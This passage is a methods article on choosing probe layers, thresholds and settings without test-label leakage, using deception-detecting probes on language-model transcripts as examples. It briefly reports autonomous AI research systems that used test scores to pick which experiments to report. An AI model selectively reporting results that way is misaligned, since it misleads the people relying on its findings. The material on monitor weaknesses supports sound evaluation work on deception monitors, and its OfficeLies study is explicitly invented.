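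A team monitoring for deception could use known honest conversations and unlabelled traffic in the same way, but deception may be rare. If 1% of the traffic is deceptive, probes with true AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.9 have pseudo-AUCs of 0.502 and 0.504. With 10,000 known honest conversations and 10,000 unlabelled ones, the standard error of one pseudo-AUC is about 0.004, twice the difference between the two probes. Any difference in topic or style between the known honest conversations and the traffic could easily affect the pseudo-AUC more than the deception does.

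### Simulated outliers

Researchers can tune a detector of unfamiliar images on outliers they create themselves. Mondal and colleagues held known classes out of training to serve as outliers. They also tried two substitutes that take less work, images of random noise and ordinary images with tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier.

The choice of substitute matters most for detectors with many settings. For PLF, which has seven settings, held-out classes gave the best result on 22 of 27 combinations of network and test outliers. For ASH, which has one setting, they were best on only four combinations, and noise or altered images usually worked better.

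Holding out classes also requires choosing how many to hold out. Mondal and colleagues choose the number by checking the tuned detector on fresh samples of the simulated outliers. On a benchmark with 200 classes, this check led to holding out too few classes for three of the five detectors. Holding out 30 would have raised their average AUROC by about 0.9 points, but a user would have needed real outliers to know that.

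### Avoiding the choice

A team can also combine several layers instead of choosing one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each of six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the way through the network, and averaged the scores of the probes whose training loss was below 0.6. A probe that gave every case a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69, so this threshold removes only layers where the probe learned very little. The lenient threshold keeps the result from depending only on the layer that fits the training data best.

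Averaging the probes' scores protects against a bad choice of probe but usually does worse than a perfect choice. Suppose there are six probes, each from a different layer. Three have an AUROC of 0.80 on the real task and the other three are useless there. If their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and any two probes have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the average has an AUROC of 0.71. Picking one probe at random would give 0.65 on average, and an oracle would get 0.80. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging gives only 0.67, because the useless probes weaken the signal and cancel little of the noise.

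Mallen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses every layer without averaging. They recorded the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new set of scores lay from the usual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. The detector did worse on the three datasets where the model answered Bob and Alice in similar ways, which suggests that it picked up differences in the answers and not just the presence of Bob's name.

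Fixing a middle layer in advance is simpler still. In Lee and colleagues' tests on hallucinations, logistic regression on the middle layer recovered about two-thirds of the gap between the last layer and the oracle layer. The same layer may not suit every purpose. Bajwa and Poesio found that sycophancy was easiest to detect at layer 19 of 32, but steering had the largest effect on the model's judgement of sycophancy at layers 6 to 10.

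### Spending a small labelling budget

A team that can afford a few labels should spend them on cases where its candidates disagree. If 20 probes all flag a conversation, labelling it can't show which probe is best. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, turned this idea into a procedure called Model Selector:

1. Give each candidate model the same probability of being the best.
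2. Find the unlabelled item whose label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best model most, and have a person label it.
3. Multiply the probability of each model that got the item right by 1 − ε and of each model that got it wrong by ε, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the model with the most correct answers on the labelled items.

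Here ε is the best model's error rate. Suppose two of three probes flag a conversation and the third does not. If a person then labels the conversation honest, the third probe's probability of being best rises from 33% to 82% when ε is 0.1, but only to 48% when ε is 0.35. Okanovic and colleagues found that such large jumps after a single label led to poor choices, and that a higher ε often worked better.

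One can choose ε without labels by treating the models' most common prediction for each item as correct and finding the value that works best on those assumed labels. The value chosen this way was within 0.01 of the one the true labels would have given. The assumed labels were useful for tuning the procedure, but they were not reliable enough to replace it by picking the best model directly.

Okanovic and colleagues tested Model Selector on 18 collections of models, more than 1,500 models in total. It found the best model with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival procedure. To come within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy, it needed fewer labels than the best rival in 14 collections, the same number in one and more in three. The largest increase, 24%, was on a dataset where conditions had changed considerably since the models were trained. There the procedure set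 ε to 0.5, which gives every model the same factor whether it is right or wrong, so it in effect chose items at random.

The winner's score on the labelled items is not an estimate of its accuracy in use, because the procedure selects items on which the models disagree and the winner is whichever model did best on them. A team that wants to report a score needs a separate, randomly chosen set of labelled items.

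### The labels behind a label-free rule

Researchers usually choose which label-free rule to recommend by testing the candidates on labeled benchmarks. Mallen and colleagues proposed the earliest-informative-layer rule partly because they had seen how well the middle layers transferred to Bob's prompts, then used it to report results on the same models and datasets. Musgrave and colleagues compared 35 versions of their validators and used the true target accuracies to pick the best one for each training method. The losses of 1.7 to 6.3 points are therefore what a user could expect after being told which validator to use.

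Their data also allow a check on that advice. They picked the validators on 30 tasks and left out one, recognising digits on coloured backgrounds, because it behaved so differently. The table shows how four of the recommended pairs did on that task, where a model without adaptation scores 57.6%.

| Training method and validator | Average loss against the oracle, 30 tasks | Digit task, oracle | Digit task, validator |
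|---|---|---|---|
| MCC with ClassAMI | 2.3 points | 69.0% | 49.9% |
| ATDOC with BNM, which rewards confident and varied predictions | 1.7 points | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| DANN with source accuracy | 5.4 points | 92.2% | 57.6% |
| GVB with source accuracy | 6.3 points | 78.8% | 57.6% |

Only one of the ten pairs, ATDOC with BNM, beat the unadapted model, and three of the others scored below 25%. This result comes from a single task with a smaller network, so it can't show how often the advice would fail. But a user with an unusual task and no labels would have had no warning that the advice might fail.

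This kind of circularity is less serious than choosing a layer on the test set. Picking one rule for a whole field is a single decision based on many datasets, so chance is unlikely to inflate the result much. The larger risk, as with any transferred selection, is that the benchmarks differ from the user's task. A rule is more credible when it works on data that was not used to design it. The pseudo-AUC began as a practical shortcut for Brainomaly on the Alzheimer's and headache data. When Siddiquee and colleagues applied it to other detectors on seven other medical image datasets, it usually picked a better checkpoint than the final one. Using it instead of the final checkpoint raised the AUC of one brain tumour detector from 0.293 to 0.888, but lowered the AUC of another detector, on a different tumour dataset, from 0.873 to 0.812.

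### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Selection can't correct an error that all the candidates share. If the probes at all 32 layers detect role-play instead of lying, both a vote among them and their average will confidently detect role-play. Borrowed labels may also hide the problem if the lies in the borrowed data come from role-play.

Active selection is particularly likely to miss a shared error. When every candidate gets an item wrong, Okanovic and colleagues' procedure multiplies all the probabilities by ε, and rescaling then restores them. Labeling such an item therefore doesn't help choose a model, so the procedure avoids it.

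A team can look for shared errors by labelling some items on which all the candidates agree. If the candidates are all wrong on 10% of those items, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such mistake 88% of the time. The team would then know that it needs different candidates rather than a better way to choose among them. This check works only if the labeller can recognise the mistake. If a lie in a conversation fools both the probes and the labeller, the labeller will mark every probe correct.

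## How to check a reported gain for label use

Researchers rarely state outright that they chose a setting on the test set, so a reader usually has to work it out from the methods and results. Four steps will find most cases:

1. List every choice between the raw data and the headline number, such as the prompt, the layer, the stopping point and the threshold.
2. For each choice, find out which data decided it and by what measure.
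3. Count the options that the researchers tried for each method, including the rival methods.
4. Check whether a dataset used for selection appears again in the results.

Here is an invented results paragraph:

> We trained our probe on 2,000 role-play dialogues and tested it on OfficeLies, a set of 600 agent transcripts, 90 of them deceptive. Averaging activations over the whole reply worked better than using the last token or the first five. Performance peaked at layer 19 of 32, where our probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a standard last-layer probe. With the best threshold, our probe had an F1 of 0.65.

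| Choice | Options for the new probe | Data that decided it | Options for the standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to average | 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Layer | 32 | Probably OfficeLies, the only test mentioned | 1 |
| Penalty and length of training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threshold | Every possible value | Probably OfficeLies | No F1 given |

The new probe may have had 3 × 32 = 96 chances at a high score, while the standard probe apparently had one. An AUROC near 0.86 on this test set has a standard error of about 0.025. If the 96 versions were equally good and made independent errors, the best score would be about 0.06 too high, which is more than the 0.05 lead. If their errors were correlated at 0.9, it would be about 0.02 too high. Layer 19 may really be better than the last layer, but then the standard probe would probably improve there too. A reader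 should therefore look for the standard probe's score at its own best layer, which is often in an appendix.

The text of a paper doesn't always show whether a method used test labels. In the audits of UB-GOLD and of domain adaptation, the code revealed uses that the papers had not described. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied papers written by two AI systems that carry out research on their own. Neither system trained on test data, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to report. A language model that audited the papers for such flaws was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

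### Nested cross-validation

Researchers can check their own gains more directly with nested cross-validation. To choose among 32 layers, a team would:

1. Split its labelled conversations into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other four parts for every layer, and pick the layer with the highest average.
3. Fit a probe at that layer on all four parts, and score it on the part set aside.
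4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

The rounds may pick different layers, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works rather than any one layer. To get a probe to use, the team runs the second step once more on all its data.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of models to fit as K_o(K_i·|Λ| + 1), for K_o outer parts, K_i inner parts and |Λ| settings. Five outer parts, five inner parts and 32 layers require 805 fits. This takes little compute for a linear probe, but a lot if each fit means fine-tuning a language model. Baygin and colleagues also warn that nested estimates are noisier, and that dependent records, such as brain recordings from the same person, must stay in the same part. Likewise, a team should keep all the turns of a conversation, and any paraphrases or translations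 of it, in one part.

Nested cross-validation checks only the choices that its inner rounds repeat. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and finds differences of only +0.005 and −0.026 in AUROC. The paper describes the check as covering both the layer and the number of dimensions the probe uses, but the inner rounds searched only the number of dimensions. The ordinary version also fixed that number at eight instead of using the best-scoring one. So the small differences are no evidence that choosing the layer was harmless.

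### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

A simpler check is to split the test set randomly in half, make the selection on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Repeating this with new splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

The earlier example had 32 layers with real differences between them, a best test score of 0.803 and an expected true AUROC of 0.766 for the chosen layer. Choosing on half of the data is less precise, so the chosen layer's expected true AUROC falls to 0.757. The team should also expect to report 0.757, because it scores the layer on the other half, which played no part in the choice. The check removes all of the inflation, but the expected score is 0.009 below the expected true AUROC of a layer chosen on the full data.

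### Rerunning everything on shuffled labels

Researchers can also apply the idea behind the re-deal test to a whole pipeline, to see how high it would score if the labels were unrelated to the data. They shuffle the labels, repeat every step that uses them, including the choice of layer, and record the final score. They do this a few hundred times and compare the real score with the scores from the shuffled labels.

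Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in a small language model, using 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The best layer had an AUROC of 0.938. Vicidomini then repeated the search over layers 200 times, each time swapping the labels at random within pairs. The best layer in these runs still averaged 0.588, and it exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. No shuffled run reached 0.938, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

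A shuffled-label baseline that leaves out the search over layers understates the score that chance alone can produce. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached as much as 0.622. A best-layer score on real labels should be compared with the best-layer score on shuffled labels.

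The 2026 study that came closest to a full check, Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism*, left out the same step. Jalal-Kamali gave 100 requests to Llama 3.3 70B that conflicted mildly with the model's values, and it answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali trained probes at every fourth layer to predict whether the model would ask one, using the activations just before the reply. The study used an inner round of cross-validation to choose the penalty on each probe's weights, and reran the procedure on shuffled labels 200 times per layer.

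The comparison with shuffled runs accounts for the choice of penalty but not the choice of layer. The headline accuracy of 0.87 is the highest of about 20 layers, and Jalal-Kamali compared each layer only with its own shuffled runs. Picking the best layer probably had a small effect, because accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, and every layer from 16 onward beat all of its shuffled runs. With almost no extra work, Jalal-Kamali could have used the same 200 shuffles at every layer, taken the highest score across layers for each shuffle, and compared 0.87 with those scores.

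Jalal-Kamali also steered the model at layer 40 because it lay in the middle of this plateau. The accuracy curve came from all 100 requests, including the 50 later used to test the steering, so the test labels slightly influenced that choice too. This influence is unlikely to explain the result, since changing the steering strength moved the rate of clarifying questions from 0% to 86%.

Running hundreds of shuffles can be quick. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels, so most of the calculation happens only once per layer. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

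Steering vectors also need a shuffled-label control. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built vectors that change how often a model proposes harmful actions with software tools. A vector carried over from a smaller model raised the rate in Llama 3.1 70B by 27.5 percentage points, but a vector built from shuffled labels, at the same layer and strength, raised it by 46.5 points. Random vectors changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in the larger models, so using them as the only control would make the effect look specific to the transferred vector.

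### False gains without test labels

A comparison can be misleading even if nobody uses the test labels to make choices. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines image classifiers that route information through different internal paths. Probes often predict a classifier's mistakes better when they are given routing signals as well as the classifier's confidence. Researchers have taken this to mean that routing contains extra information about mistakes.

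Liang and colleagues tested that inference on data where it had to be false. They kept the real confidences and routing signals but replaced the record of which answers were right with random draws that depended only on confidence. They then compared a probe that used only confidence with one that also used routing signals, and counted a detection when the second probe's predicted probabilities were clearly better on two measures.

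| Test on data with no extra signal | False detections |
|---|---|
| Small neural network, confidence only as the baseline | 308 of 600 |
| Small neural network, four kinds of baseline | 528 of 1,920 |
| Linear probe, four kinds of baseline | 0 of 1,920 |

The cause was that the software kept the training checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, but the comparison was based on probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so it can stop improving while the probabilities are still poor. To isolate this effect, Liang and colleagues trained each probe for 100 passes through the data and compared two checkpoints from the same run. Choosing by accuracy gave 50 false detections in 120 tests, and choosing by log loss, which scores the probabilities themselves, gave none. In a second implementation, the count fell from 83 of 120 to zero.

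The average pass chosen by accuracy was 18 for the baseline and 37 for the probe with routing, compared with 56 and 42 when chosen by log loss. Most of the apparent gain arose because the baseline had stopped too early. Replacing the routing signals with random numbers produced the same false gains. A reader should therefore check which measure was used to make each choice, as well as which data.

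A positive result from the corrected comparison is reliable, but the comparison misses small effects. Liang and colleagues added a weak real signal to two datasets, and the comparison found it in 0 of 20 tests on each. A different method found it in 11 of 20 tests on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. This method swaps routing signals between images, using an estimate of which signals usually accompany which outputs, and refits the probe each time. On the data with no added signal, it gave 59 false detections in 3,840 tests. These results concern image classifiers, and many of the tests share the same data. Still, any comparison in which two probes train at different speeds could have this problem.

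### Selection with a guarantee

Some recent methods choose settings with a statistical guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe an approach called learn-then-test. The user sets a tolerable error rate α and an acceptable chance δ of choosing a setting that exceeds it. The method then works as follows:

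1. Fix a list of K settings before looking at the calibration data, which are labelled examples set aside for this choice.
2. Measure each setting's error rate r on the n calibration examples.
3. Compute p = exp(−2n(α − r)²) if r is below α, and p = 1 otherwise. A small p means that a setting whose true error rate exceeded α would rarely score this well.
4. Accept every setting with p ≤ δ/K, and choose freely among those accepted.

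With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting has a true error rate of at most α. The method does not guarantee that the chosen setting is the best, and it may accept no settings.

Suppose a team compares 20 alarm thresholds, wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and accepts a 10% chance of failure. A threshold with a measured rate of 2% would need about 2,900 honest conversations to pass. An exact calculation for yes-or-no errors reduces this to about 350. The team can also test the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full δ (10%) instead of δ/K (0.5%).

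In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, 12 versions of an image classifier had to keep their error rate below 20%. Ordinary tuning chose a version that broke this limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for learn-then-test. Among the versions that learn-then-test accepted, Farzaneh and Simeone chose the one with the lowest measured error. That version also has the smallest p-value, so whenever learn-then-test accepts any version, it picks the same one as ordinary tuning. It breaks the limit less often because it picks no version when the evidence is too weak.

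This guarantee suits limits on harm, such as Raj's strictest limit on the side effects of steering, which most of the chosen settings exceeded on fresh data. It makes held-out selection safer, but it assumes that the calibration examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases in use. It therefore doesn't help a user who has no labels from that distribution.

Automatic judges can reduce the number of labels needed. The method averages the judge's verdicts over many unlabelled cases, then corrects the average using the judge's errors on a few labelled ones. In a test on wireless scheduling, 80 true labels were enough to accept 94% of the good settings, compared with 59% without the judge. But Farzaneh and Simeone simulated that judge, and its scores followed the true outcomes exactly apart from their scale and a small constant error, which makes it much more regular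 than real judges.

### A format for reporting results

Researchers could make much of this checking unnecessary by reporting three scores for every method. The table gives invented scores for the OfficeLies study, which is also invented.

| Method | Settings tried | Oracle | Held-out, 200 labels | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Standard probe | 96 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

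Below the table, the researchers would state the selection rules they fixed before seeing any test scores. Here the held-out rule picks the setting with the highest AUROC on 200 separate labeled transcripts, and the label-free rule uses the middle layer and averages over the whole reply. The original lead of 0.05 shrinks to 0.01 when both probes use oracle selection and disappears when both use the held-out rule. A lead of 0.02 remains for users without labels, who may be the probe's intended users. A study that claims success under new conditions should add a column for transferred selection.

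The number of settings should include those tried during development, which researchers forget unless their software logs every run that uses the test set. Researchers should also record when they chose each rule, because a rule chosen after seeing the test scores isn't label-free.

The main difficulty is getting enough labels, especially when positive cases are rare. Bonás and colleagues used separate groups of scenarios for each step: 35 to build the vectors, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the 16 scenarios produced 2,560 responses, only two of them unsafe. Both came from the same family of related requests, so Bonás and colleagues in effect chose the layer from a single example. When they resampled the 11 families to estimate the uncertainty, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained no unsafe response. They acknowledge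 that this layer is less reliable, and that their intervals for the final effects leave out the uncertainty from selection.

Splitting scarce data into selection and test halves can make a single reported score less accurate. Suppose a team has 40 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts and a probe with an AUROC near 0.80. The standard error is about 0.04 when the probe is scored on all the transcripts and 0.06 when it is scored on half. Choosing among 32 layers on the full set would inflate the score by about 0.03 if the errors in the layers' scores had a correlation of 0.9. The held-out score could therefore be further from the truth on average than the oracle score, although its errors would not consistently favour the method. Swapping the halves and averaging the two held-out scores recovers most of the lost precision.

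Swapping can't help if all the positive cases come from one source, as they did for Qwen, because that source can be used to choose the layer or to score it, but not both. The team would then do better to fix the layer in advance and keep every positive case for the test. It can still report the rule and the number of settings tried, because doing so uses no labels.
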